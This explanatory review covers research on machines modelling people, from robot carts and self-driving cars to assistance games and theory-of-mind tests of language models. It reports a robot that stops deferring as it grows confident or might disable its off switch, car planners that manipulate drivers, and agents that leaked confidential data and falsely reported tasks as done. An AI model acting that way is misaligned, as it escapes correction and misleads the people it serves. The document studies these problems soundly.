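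Suppose a robot cart and a porter approach a narrow doorway from opposite sides. The cart loses two seconds if it waits, and ten if they meet in the middle and it has to back out. A planner that treats the porter as part of the environment measures his speed, assumes it will stay the same, and waits if they would collide, just as it would for a rolling barrel.

A planner that relies on data might find that porters stopped for carts on 70 per cent of past occasions. Going ahead would then lose 0.3 × 10 = 3 seconds on average, so the cart should wait. If porters had stopped 90 per cent of the time, going ahead would lose only one second on average, and the cart should go. With enough records, the planner could also learn how porters react when a cart speeds up, but it would have little data for predicting their reaction if the cart did something new.

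The third kind of planner models the porter's goal and expectations. He wants to get a tray of glasses to bay four, and he believes this cart will wait for him because carts always have. The planner can predict that he will keep walking unless something changes his mind, and that a beep from the cart might do so.

*Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) describes a similar range of models in research on self-driving cars. The simplest assume that other drivers will keep their current velocity, and more complicated ones learn from data how people drive. Others assume that drivers change their plans in response to the car, either as teammates who share its aim or as players in a game with their own aims.

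### Models inside models

A planner that reasons about the porter's expectations also has to model itself. What he does depends on what he thinks the cart will do, which depends on what he thinks the cart expects him to do, and so on without end.

Level-k reasoning, which comes from experimental economics, cuts this off at a fixed depth. A level-0 player follows a simple rule without thinking about anyone else. A level-1 player chooses the best response to a level-0 player, a level-2 player to a level-1 player, and so on. If a level-0 porter's rule is to keep walking, a level-1 cart waits for him. A level-2 porter expects the cart to wait, so he keeps walking, and a level-3 cart waits for him.

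Deeper reasoning doesn't always help. If the porter and the cart both reason at level 1, both wait, and if both reason at level 2, they meet in the doorway. The cart does best when it reasons exactly one level deeper than the porter. That may not be very deep, since the economists Camerer, Ho and Chong found in 2004 that an average of about one and a half steps fitted people's choices in many experimental games.

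Interactive POMDPs apply the same idea to longer tasks. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a planning problem in which the planner can't see everything that matters, so it assigns probabilities to the possible states of the world and updates them as it observes more. In an interactive POMDP, which Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi introduced in 2005, these states include possible models of the other agent. Each model specifies what the other agent wants and believes, and those beliefs may include models of the planner.

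The amount of computation grows quickly because the planner has to solve a planning problem for every model it considers. Five models of the porter add five problems. If each modeled porter considers five models of the cart, that adds 25 more, for a total of 30. The total is 155 at a depth of three and 780 at a depth of four. Each problem can itself be hard to solve, and real planners may need far more than five models.

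Engineers therefore usually simplify the interaction. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) avoids the infinite regress by treating driving as a leader-follower game, in which the autonomous car moves first and the human sees its move and responds. Each autonomous car also models its influence on only one human driver and treats everyone else's actions as fixed.

### Learning to cook with people

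In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested whether even a crude human model helps an agent work with people. They built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two players share a kitchen. The players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, then dish it up and serve it, which earns each of them 20 points. The five kitchens posed different difficulties. One was so cramped that the players easily collided, and another separated them so that neither could make soup alone.

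Programs had already learned to beat experts at games such as Go by playing against copies of themselves, without studying people. Carroll and colleagues explained why this might fail in a cooperative game. An agent that overestimates its opponent may score more than it expected, but overestimating a partner can ruin the task. In one of their examples, an agent playing against a human expects to score 3 if she plays perfectly, but she makes a mistake and it scores 7. In a cooperative version, the agent chooses the branch where perfect teamwork would earn 8, but she makes a mistake and they both get 1.

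Some agents trained only with copies of themselves, and others trained in a small population of agents. For the agents with a human model, the researchers recorded 12 to 17 games between pairs of people in each kitchen and trained a neural network to copy the players' moves. They then trained an agent to score as highly as possible with this imitation as its partner. The agent learned to work with the imitation as if it were part of the kitchen, so it was using the data-based approach and never had to infer what anyone wanted. The researchers set aside half the recordings to train a second imitation, which stood in for a human during testing.

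The agents trained without human data did very well with each other but far worse with the stand-in. The agents trained with the imitation did much better with the stand-in. Sixty people recruited online then each played with one type of agent. Teams that included an agent trained with the imitation scored higher in three kitchens and about as well as the better alternative in the other two. The overall advantage was statistically significant.

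The advantage was smaller with real people than with the stand-in, perhaps because people learned to work around their partners' habits. The researchers excluded games in which people seemed to be testing the agent instead of cooking. When they included these games, the advantage over agents trained by self-play fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

The agents' mistakes suggest what the human model contributed. In one kitchen, a self-play agent waited for soup from the top pot while its human partner filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, agents trained without human data acted as if everyone would go round the same way, and kept bumping into people until they moved. But a human model can also cause mistakes. Carroll and colleagues' planning program did well when it had the exact model of its partner, but when they gave it the other imitation, which was slightly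 different, it often got stuck in a loop and earned little or nothing.

Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their main result. The imitation behaved less predictably than a self-play agent, so training with it might have prepared the agent for a wider range of situations. They thought this unlikely, but acknowledged that sufficiently varied training might make up most of the difference.

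In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained an agent with varied partners, using no data from human games. They first trained 32 agents by self-play and kept three versions of each, from before training, halfway through and at the end. A new agent then learned to cook with all 96. The less trained versions prepared it for clumsy partners, and the different self-play runs prepared it for partners with different habits. The partners did not learn during this stage, so the new agent had to adapt to them.

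The researchers also trained a version using only the fully trained partners. The table shows the average number of soups that each version and its test partner delivered per game.

| Test partner | Trained with partners at three skill levels | Trained with skilled partners only |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of a human | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| New self-play agents of varied skill | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agent | 8.6 | 1.0 |

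Next, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with various partners. They delivered more soups with the agent whose training partners spanned three skill levels than with any other type, including an agent trained with an imitation of humans, as in the earlier study. They also preferred it as a partner, though its lead over the imitation-trained agent was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047). The imitation-trained agent may have been at a disadvantage, because Strouse and colleagues recorded only five human games per kitchen. But they reported that their imitations performed about as well as the earlier ones, better in three kitchens and worse in two.

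So an agent can learn to cook with people without studying people first. It still needs to be able to respond to different partners, and Strouse and colleagues' agent learned this from other programs. Their method also requires a known goal, which in this game was always to deliver as many soups as possible. They acknowledged that their agent was not designed to infer what people prefer, and that it might be a poor partner if people approached a task in ways its reward did not reflect.

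*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example of this weakness. In a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes, an agent trained by Strouse and colleagues' method added onions even when a human partner wanted to use only tomatoes, so the pair made mixed soups that nobody had ordered. The paper proposes training agents with partners who have many different preferences, including ones that don't maximise the score.

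Training an agent on deliberately different conventions can also help it work with people. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports a test with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen, where an agent trained this way scored higher with them than an expert human partner did. But this result comes from a single kitchen, and the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045).

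### Cars that plan around their effect on drivers

Players in the cooking game receive the same reward, but drivers have different places to go. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (2016), Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues wanted autonomous cars to do more than predict other drivers' paths and keep out of the way. A car that only does this is defensive and hard for others to read, and it doesn't account for how other drivers respond to its actions.

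Their planner represents the human driver as someone with a reward function of her own, and works out her best response to each plan the car could follow:

driver's response to a plan = the action that is best for the driver, given that plan

car's choice = the plan that is best for the car, given the driver's response

On a poster about this work, Sadigh and colleagues compare two ways for a car to change lanes. The car merges behind a human driver if it treats her as a moving obstacle, but in front of her if it expects her to brake when it pulls out. The planner also found less obvious tactics, such as backing up slightly at a junction to get the human to go first, or blocking two lanes to get her to move into a third. It found these manoeuvres by searching for the best outcome, and nobody had programmed them as signals. A user study suggested that the car could change human drivers' behaviour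 in the ways it planned.

Backing up is considerate if the human driver wants to go first, while blocking two lanes may force her to go somewhere she doesn't want to. The planner finds both moves the same way, by predicting how she will respond and evaluating whether that response serves the car's objective. *Maximizing Road Capacity* acknowledges that a car optimising its own reward can "implicitly manipulate" a human driver, though there the aim was more efficient use of the road. This overlap between coordination and manipulation is one reason some researchers have proposed building systems that don't model humans at all.

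A car can use the same model to be polite. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* proposes including inconvenience to the other driver in the car's calculations, measured by how much worse off the car's behaviour makes her. The car needs a model of what she wants whether it is to avoid inconveniencing her or to exploit her. Including her inconvenience gives her interests some weight in the car's choice, even when ignoring them would make its trip faster.

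A planner can also influence a driver in order to learn about her. In *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023), a car has to estimate how fast a driver wants to go, so it chooses actions that should provoke a revealing reaction. It uses the reaction to correct its model of her, which lets it influence her more precisely.

This kind of influence may not last. *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2022) describes a study in which people repeatedly met an autonomous car designed to slow them down. Online participants chose whether to yield to the car or pass it, and they passed it more often by the end. In-person participants got further along the road in their last encounter than in their first. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) concludes that drivers learned to ignore the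 car's manoeuvres or to anticipate and avoid them.

The car's model left out this learning. It represented the driver as someone who responds sensibly to the car's current plan but doesn't remember its earlier tricks. The results are reassuring about planners with this omission, but a planner that also modelled how people learn might keep its influence for longer. According to the 2025 work, designers need a new framework if they want robots to manage their influence over many encounters.

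### Learning what a person wants while helping her

The planner in the driving work needs a model of what the driver wants before it can predict her response, but an assistant in someone's home has to learn what that person wants as it works. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes the assistance game, in which a robot acts to satisfy a person's preferences without being given them in advance.

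Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward function from her behaviour, much as inverse planning infers a goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two problems with using it alone to build assistants. If a robot learned that its user wanted coffee in the morning and adopted her reward function, it would try to get coffee for itself. The method also assumes that the user acts as efficiently as she would if nobody were watching. Someone who wants a robot to learn would slow down, explain what she is doing and show it where she keeps the spare coffee.

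In their game, the human and the robot both act, and each sees the state of the world and the other's actions. Both receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that represents what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value of θ and updates these probabilities as it watches the human act. Because the shared reward depends on the true θ, the robot can do better by learning about θ, and the human benefits from teaching it.

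In one of the researchers' examples, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ to the human and each staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ can be anything from 0 to 1. The human first makes two items in total, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her, and one of each is worth 1.00. If she were alone, she would make two staples. But if she does that when the robot is watching, it will infer that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, the robot will infer that she likes them about equally and make 50 of each, worth 50. By making one of each, she gives up 0.02 now and gains 4.1 later. With the best pair of strategies, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. If she ignored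 the robot, she would do so only when θ was exactly 0.5.

A planner that treats the human as part of the environment can learn that certain actions tend to go with certain preferences, but it doesn't represent her as choosing an action because of what the robot will learn from it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared efficient demonstrations with instructive ones in a simulated navigation task, using 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences. The robot did better after the instructive demonstrations. It learned best when it modeled the human as fairly reliable but not perfect.

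This game is also easier to solve than most games with hidden information, because θ is the only thing the human knows that the robot doesn't. The robot can summarise what it has learned as a set of probabilities for θ, and the pair can find their best strategies by solving a single POMDP. Solving it can still take a lot of computation. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a much faster method, which also drops the assumption that the human is perfectly rational.

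The solution assumes that both players follow strategies worked out together in advance, which avoids endless reasoning about what each expects of the other. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accepted that nobody can program a human in this way. A real user may not know how the robot interprets her actions, and a lesson that would be clear to another person could mislead the robot.

### When it pays to ask

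A robot can also learn from a person's decision to switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot whose goal is to do what is best for a human, but which isn't sure what that is. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose an assistant has found a cheaper hotel for a user's trip and could change her booking. There is a probability of 0.8 that the change would be good for her, with a value of +10. There is a probability of 0.2 that it would be bad, with a value of −20, because she chose the original hotel for a reason the assistant doesn't know, such as a wedding there. Doing nothing is worth 0. If the assistant makes the change without asking, the expected value is

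0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4

If the assistant asks and she always decides correctly, she approves the good change and rejects the bad one, so asking is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. Now suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability ε, whether the change is good or bad. The value of asking becomes

0.8 × 10 × (1 − ε) − 0.2 × 20 × ε = 8 − 12ε

| How often she decides wrongly | Value of asking | Value of acting at once | Better choice |
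|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 8 | 4 | Ask |
| 10% of the time | 6.8 | 4 | Ask |
| One time in three | 4 | 4 | Either |
| Half the time (a coin flip) | 2 | 4 | Act at once |

The assistant should ask only if ε is below 1/3. A planner that treats the user as part of the environment might instead model her answer as random, allowing the change with a fixed probability p whether or not it is good for her. Asking would then be worth 4p, which is at most 4. Such an assistant would change the booking without asking, even if she knew all about the wedding and would have told it straight away. Asking looks beneficial only if the assistant models her answer as depending on what is good for her.

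The kind of mistake she makes also matters. If she wrongly rejects 40 per cent of good changes but never approves a bad one, asking is worth 4.8, so the assistant should still ask. If she also approves 40 per cent of bad changes, asking is worth only 3.2. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any pattern of human error and any beliefs the robot has, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

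Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that when the human is perfectly rational, the robot never does worse by letting her decide whether it takes an action. If it is uncertain whether the action would be good or bad for her, letting her decide is strictly better. But they didn't think robots should always defer to people. An autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch, because the car has a roughly correct estimate of what it should do and the toddler can't judge whether it is driving well.

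The toddler example also shows why critics find this account of deference fragile. The robot defers because it is uncertain, so it has less reason to defer as it becomes more confident. Suppose the hotel assistant studies the user's messages and raises its probability that the change is good from 0.8 to 0.98. Acting at once is now worth 9.4, and asking is worth 9.8 − 10.2ε. The assistant should now ask only if the user makes mistakes less than about 4 per cent of the time, compared with a third before. If it becomes certain that the change is good, asking gains nothing even if she is a perfect judge, and any chance that she will wrongly refuse is a reason not to ask.

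Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference. An assistant that stops asking because it is certain what is best for her could still be wrong. If it never considered that she might have chosen the hotel for a wedding, it could read all her messages and become more and more confident in the wrong answer. When she refused the change, it would conclude that she had made a mistake.

Designers could program an assistant to remain uncertain, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that a robot is less useful when it is more uncertain than its evidence justifies, and that the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from. They also noted that, in their game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the robot could learn in other ways, it might have a reason to disable the switch, find out more, and then decide for itself.

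The human might also lack information that the robot has. In the hotel example, the user may not know that the new hotel is next to a building site, so she approves a change she would have rejected if she had known. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the game to cases where the players don't observe everything. An assistant can sometimes reduce her errors by telling her what it knows before it asks, which makes her answer more useful to both.

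### Building the model on the spot

In all of these studies, researchers decided in advance what information about people the planner could use. They recorded games in each kitchen, specified what drivers value, or listed the possible preferences. An assistant in someone's home would often encounter situations that nobody had prepared it for.

In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) used a language model to build a human model suited to each situation. Their system, LIRAS, reads a description of a scene and writes a short formal account of the objects in it, the actions available, and the goals and beliefs the person might have. It then infers her goals and beliefs from images of her movements, using inverse planning. LIRAS leaves out whatever it doesn't need. For example, if the person can see everything, her beliefs match the facts,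 so the system doesn't represent them separately.

Some of the tests used mazes in which a player collects coloured keys to reach a gem. The same movements appeared under different written rules. In one version a key opened one door of the same colour, and in another each door needed two keys. So a player who picks up a second red key might be heading for a different gem depending on the rules, and an observer has to combine the text with the pictures to work out which.

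Across these and other tests, LIRAS matched people's judgements more closely than the language models it was compared with, including OpenAI's o3, even though it used a smaller model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. The match was much worse when the language model drew the final conclusions itself instead of passing its formal account to the inverse-planning program. This supports combining the two methods, though newer language models might need less help. The scenes were simple grids, and Ying and colleagues had the system read them one square at a time because it was unreliable with whole scenes. LIRAS only interprets people's actions, so an assistant using it would still need a planner to decide what to do with its conclusions.

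Fung, Bachrach and colleagues at Meta (2025) propose in *Embodied AI Agents* that smart glasses, virtual characters and robots should have a "mental world model" of the user alongside a model of the physical world. One of their projects trains models to predict what a smart-glasses wearer is trying to do from what the glasses pick up. The paper mostly describes a research programme, so it is not evidence that such assistants already understand their users well.

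Fung and colleagues distinguish coaching someone through a physical task, such as assembling furniture, from tutoring her in a subject such as mathematics. They note that language models can solve many mathematical problems but weren't designed to teach people to solve them. A tutor that modelled a pupil only as she is now might predict that she will fail the next problem, and so give her the answer. To help her learn, it would also have to predict how she will change, including whether a hint today would let her solve a similar problem alone next week. The driving planners lacked such a model. A system that had one could use it to teach people, or to keep influencing them after they have learned to recognise its tactics.

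## How well language models track what people believe and want

A tutor choosing a pupil's next problem, or an assistant deciding whether to ask before it changes a booking, needs to understand the person accurately. Neural networks can learn to model others from examples, and language models have learned from a huge amount of writing about what people believe and want. Researchers disagree about what the models learned from this writing. They have also found that a model can correctly state what someone believes and then ignore that belief when choosing what to do.

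### A network that learned by watching

*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) introduced ToMnet, a network that learned to predict other agents' behaviour from records of their moves on small grids of walls and coloured objects. Unlike inverse planning, ToMnet had no built-in assumption that agents act sensibly.

ToMnet has three parts. The first condenses an agent's past behaviour into a short list of numbers that describes its character, such as which object it likes. The second summarises what the agent has done so far on the current grid, as a stand-in for its present state of mind. The third combines these summaries with the current scene to predict the agent's next move and the object it will take.

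To create false beliefs, Rabinowitz and colleagues used agents that could remember what they had seen but saw only a five-by-five window around themselves. Each agent earned the most by stepping on a marked square and then taking its favourite of four objects. One time in ten, the four objects changed places when the agent reached the marked square. An agent close enough to see the change would adjust its route, while one too far away would head back to where it had last seen its favourite. The researchers trained ToMnet, which always saw the whole grid, on 40 of these agents and tested it on 40 others.

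The test was a version of the Sally-Anne story. An agent passed the blue object it wanted and walked on to the marked square, and then the objects changed places. If the swap happened within the agent's view, ToMnet predicted that the agent would probably not turn back. If it happened out of view, ToMnet predicted that the agent would return to the old spot, even though ToMnet's input included the object's new position. However, changes that the agent could not have seen still had some effect on ToMnet's predictions.

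A 2025 paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* examined a related network, ToMnet-N, and attributed its success mainly to patterns in the training data, about a tenth of which consisted of false-belief scenarios. That can't fully explain the original ToMnet result, because ToMnet made similar predictions even when its training included no swaps. Another simple explanation is that the network learned two of the agents' habits, which are responding to what is near them and going back for favourites they have passed. A network that learned those habits would pass the test, and on such a small grid its predictions would look the same as those of a network that represented beliefs.

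Harder tests can distinguish between the two explanations. *Memory-Augmented Theory of Mind Network* (2023) describes the original test as undemanding and proposes one in which the observer has to recall what each area looked like when the agent last visited it. Rabinowitz and colleagues also trained the agents to report where they thought each object was, and ToMnet learned to predict these reports from the agents' movements alone. As with the simulated pedestrians, this was possible because the simulation provided the agents' beliefs as training data.

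### Popcorn in a chocolate bag

Michal Kosinski reported in 2023 that GPT-3.5 passed standard false-belief tests about as well as nine-year-old children. He suggested that theory of mind might have emerged as a by-product of learning language.

One test story describes a bag that holds popcorn but has the word "chocolate" on its label. Sam, who has never seen the bag before and can't see inside it, reads the label. When GPT-3.5 had to continue a sentence about what Sam believes is in the bag, it gave "chocolate" a probability of 99 per cent. It switched to popcorn with near certainty when the sentence was about what Sam would see on opening the bag.

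*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 on stories with details changed in ways that should change a character's belief. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", but the bag is transparent, so she can see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" a probability of 95 per cent when completing a sentence about what Sam believes is in the bag.

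| Version of the story | What Sam has reason to believe | Probability of "chocolate" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Chocolate | 99% |
| The bag is transparent | Popcorn | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | Nothing in particular | 98% |
| A friend she believes has told her it is popcorn | Popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Popcorn | 87% |

GPT-3.5's answer followed the label in every case, whatever Sam had seen, heard or done.

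Ullman also altered a story in which John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, then Mark moves it to a box and leaves. Kosinski had asked where John would think the cat was. Ullman had both men return and asked where Mark, who had moved the cat, would think it was. GPT-3.5 gave a probability of 99 per cent that Mark thought the cat was in the basket. This failure is the most damaging, because the story contains no new objects or complications about what the characters can perceive. Ullman suggested that the model might have been trained on so many stories like Sally and Anne's that it had learned to expect people to look in the wrong place.

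The results also depended on details unrelated to Sam, such as the spacing of the prompt. In the transparent-bag story, Ullman tried a second sentence, about which food Sam was delighted to have found, and GPT-3.5 favoured popcorn over chocolate by 58 per cent to 36. An earlier version of his paper had reported chocolate as the likelier answer, a difference he traced to an extra space between two sentences in the prompt.

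Ullman argued by analogy with multiplication that a few failures can outweigh many successes. If a machine gets a hundred products like 5 × 5 right but fails completely on 213 × 261, we shouldn't say it has learned 99 per cent of multiplication. The failure suggests that it memorised answers instead of learning the method.

Some of the errors have a milder explanation. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the transparent-container story step by step to find out where models went wrong. They concluded that models often fail to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. On this account, models lack some common sense about containers, and may reason well enough about beliefs once they have it. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that spelling out such implications resolves many of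 the errors. Doing so would not help with Mark and the cat, however, because that story doesn't involve seeing through a container.

### Better scores and harder tests

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on tests of tracking what people believe and want. In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues compared language models with people on established tests. GPT-4 matched people on false beliefs and outperformed them on irony, but had trouble recognising when someone had made a tactless remark without realising it. *Understanding Large Language Models* points out that these tests, or similar ones, were probably in GPT-4's training data, so a high score could partly reflect memory.

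Researchers responded by writing new questions. *Agentic Large Language Models*, an October 2026 textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, describes several of the resulting collections. One, ToMBench, has 2,860 questions written from scratch in English and Chinese. Another, ExploreToM, uses a search program to find stories that models get wrong. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B scored only slightly above chance on these stories.

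Training a model on ExploreToM's stories raised its accuracy by about 27 percentage points. The task may have been within the models' reach all along, or the training may have taught them how this particular generator builds its stories. Ullman had declined to publish a systematic generator of variations because he feared that models would train on its output and cover the space of examples without anyone learning whether they had the underlying ability.

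Kosinski presented a dilemma. If models pass the tests that psychologists use on children, then either the models have a theory of mind or the tests don't measure it. Ullman thought that one could reject both conclusions, even if later models passed every variation of the tests. When we judge whether someone understands us, we also consider what kind of process produced their words. It would be rude to ignore a neighbour who wishes you a nice day, but not to ignore a recording that plays the same words when a door opens. The tests could therefore be valid for children, who hear far less language than a model is trained on, and still be weak evidence that a model has a theory of mind.

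This reply makes it hard to say what behaviour would be enough, but it also gives a reason to look for evidence about the process behind it. Researchers have looked for that evidence in how models use their inferences and in the networks themselves.

van Duijn and colleagues conclude that the best current models perform on a par with people across many of these tests, but that small changes in wording or format can still mislead them. A revealing mistake is the reverse of the usual one. If a story resembles a classic false-belief test but the character actually knows the truth, models may attribute a false belief anyway. Ward, reviewing the evidence in 2025, also found it mixed. He noted an earlier finding that training models to follow instructions improved their scores, perhaps because it rewards them for taking the other speaker into account.

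### Knowing what someone thinks and using it

Most of these tests consist of direct questions about a mental state. They leave out applied theory of mind, which is the use of an inferred mental state to choose or predict an action.

SimpleToM, a set of short stories that Yuling Gu and colleagues published in 2024, tests whether models can infer what people know and use it to predict and judge their behaviour. In one story, Mary takes a can of crisps to a supermarket till, and the crisps inside have gone mouldy. The model answers whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay or complain, and whether it was reasonable of her to pay. GPT-4o answered the questions about knowledge correctly about 96 per cent of the time, but it predicted behaviour correctly only about half the time, no better than chance with two options. It judged whether the behaviour was reasonable correctly about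 15 per cent of the time, far worse than chance. It usually judged people like Mary by facts they couldn't know, even after answering that they didn't know them.

Matthew Riemer and colleagues (2024) made the same complaint about the whole field in *Theory of Mind Benchmarks Are Broken for Large Language Models*. As van Duijn and colleagues summarise the argument, most benchmarks test "literal" theory of mind, the ability to predict what another agent thinks or will do, and neglect "functional" theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to that prediction. In their example, a person who notices that an opponent always plays rock will start playing paper, but a language model may correctly predict rock and then play scissors.

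GPT-4 played a coordination game in which two players want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers. When asked, it could describe the fair solution, which is to take turns, but it didn't take turns when it played.

van Duijn and colleagues consider three possible causes for the gap. A model may lack the ability altogether and answer the questions in some other way. It may have the ability but use it only when the prompt looks like a theory-of-mind problem. Or it may represent the other's belief internally, without any connection between that representation and the part of the process that selects an action. If the model only needs a cue, asking it to think about the other player before it moves should help.

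### Playing against an opponent that adapts

Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used two games in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*. In the inspection game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee benefits from shirking when the employer doesn't inspect, so it helps to anticipate the employer's choice. In the study, 67 people and several language models played the employee for 150 rounds. The employer was an algorithm that tracked the employee's choices and also accounted for what the employee would expect it to do.

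In each round, some models only chose a move, while others first had to predict the employer's move. The table gives the average payoff per round, in points for people and cents for models, and how well the models predicted the employer's moves.

| Player | Simply choosing | Predicting first | Accuracy of the predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | about 27 | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | not tested | not tested |
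| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | better than chance |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | no different from chance |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | worse than chance |

GPT-5, which reasons before it answers without being told to, did about as well as people, and so did GPT-4.1 when it predicted first. This seems to support the idea that the older models had an ability they weren't using.

The accuracy column complicates that conclusion, because Gemini earned over 50 per cent more when it predicted first, even though most of its predictions were wrong. Something other than accurate prediction must have helped. Without predicting first, DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 shirked in at least 95 per cent of rounds, which is a poor strategy against an employer that tracks their choices. Predicting first made both vary their choices much more, and across all the groups, those that switched more often tended to earn more.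 Part of the gain may therefore have come from being harder to predict.

It is also unclear whether the models or the software turned the predictions into moves. Sohail and colleagues' methods section describes the models as making a prediction and then choosing a move, but a figure caption describes the prediction as determining the rational choice. If the software chose the moves, the improvement would not show that the models could use their predictions.

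The second game was rock-paper-scissors against algorithms that reasoned at level 0, 1 or 2. The researchers replaced the three moves with the letters J, Q and Z so that models couldn't rely on familiar associations with the game. A win scored 1 and a loss scored −1. With each extra level of reasoning in the opponent, people's average score fell by about 0.03 and DeepSeek's by 0.23, while GPT-5's rose by 0.06. GPT-5 beat the human average overall. Asking DeepSeek to predict first didn't significantly change its overall score, though its score fell less steeply against the better opponents.

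These results are good evidence that a model from 2025 can base its moves on what an opponent is likely to do. But the comparison with people was uneven, because the models had the last ten rounds written out in the prompt and no time limit, while people had to remember the earlier rounds and choose within three seconds. Also, the opponents were short algorithms, so a player could beat them by finding the pattern in their moves, without attributing any beliefs to them.

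Sohail and colleagues tried to infer the process behind the choices by fitting mathematical models of strategy to them. In the inspection game, the model that best fit both people and GPT-5 describes a player who considers how her own moves will change the opponent's expectations. But players simulated from the version fitted to GPT-5 changed their move in 43 per cent of rounds, compared with 53 per cent for GPT-5 itself. A fit like this describes a pattern in the choices, which another process could also produce.

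Results from 2025 and 2026 are mixed when the interaction depends on language. Decrypto is a word game in which players give hints that their partner should understand and an eavesdropper should not. According to van Duijn and colleagues, language models played it worse than people and even simple programs that compare word meanings, and models built to reason at length did worse than older models. Another study from 2026 found that accuracy on theory-of-mind questions tended to fall as models such as o3 and o4-mini reasoned for longer. Models reasoned more briefly and answered better with a method that made them propose several hypotheses about a character's mental state and weigh them against the character's actions. That method resembles inverse planning, so how a model reasons about people may matter more than how long it reasons.

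There is less evidence about agents that work with people for days at a time. In a 2026 trial that van Duijn and colleagues describe, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had email, a chat service and lasting memories. The agents disclosed confidential information to strangers and sometimes reported tasks as finished when they weren't. The researchers running the trial found that the agents repeatedly misjudged whom they served and what others knew. A single test question about Sam and her popcorn would not reveal this kind of mistake, because when working with people the agent has to notice for itself that someone's knowledge matters.

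The newest model in Sohail and colleagues' games was GPT-5, and they finished collecting data in October 2025. Later models may do considerably better, but a higher score on any of these tests would not show how the model produced it.

### Reading a belief inside the network

Researchers who can access a model's activations can look there for representations of what a person believes. If a model tracks the courier's belief as it reads about her and the parcel at the back entrance, its activations should differ between a version of the story in which nobody told her about the move and one in which somebody phoned to tell her.

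A probe is a small program that learns to detect such a difference. Researchers collect activations from many stories whose answers they already know, and train the probe to give the right answer for each:

P(she believes "front desk") = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · a + b)))

Here a is the list of activations, w is a list of weights that set how much each activation counts for or against the belief, and b shifts the starting point. Because the probe is so simple, it can succeed only if the activations already contain the information in an accessible form.

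*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024), by Zhu and colleagues, applies this method to two fairly small models, Mistral 7B and DeepSeek 7B. As van Duijn and colleagues explain, one set of probes could read out what the character in a story believed, and another what the reader knew to be true. In the parcel story, the first set would give the front desk and the second the back entrance, because the models represented the character's belief and the facts separately.

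The probe might only be detecting that one of the two stories contains a phone call. Good results on new stories with different wording make this less likely, but they can't show that the information affects the answer, because a probe can find information that the network never uses.

To find that out, Zhu and colleagues intervened. They pushed the activations along the direction that the probe had identified:

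new activations = a + α × w

The number α sets how hard to push along the direction. Pushing changed the models' performance on false-belief questions, including question types the researchers had not trained the probe on, so whatever that direction represents has some effect on the answers.

Even then, the activations might not represent the courier's belief. Pushing them could make the model favour the first place the story mentions, or disturb the model more generally. One check is to ask where the parcel really is. If the push changes only the model's representation of the courier's belief, the model should now answer that she will go to the back entrance, and its answer about the parcel's actual location should stay the same.

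Bortoletto and colleagues (2024) extended the probing to more models. They found that larger models and those trained to follow instructions represented beliefs more reliably. When they reworded the prompt, a model's representation of what was actually true stayed fairly stable, but its representation of the character's belief changed, even with rewordings that should have made no difference. This helps explain why models' answers about beliefs are so fragile, since the instability comes partly from the representation behind the answer.

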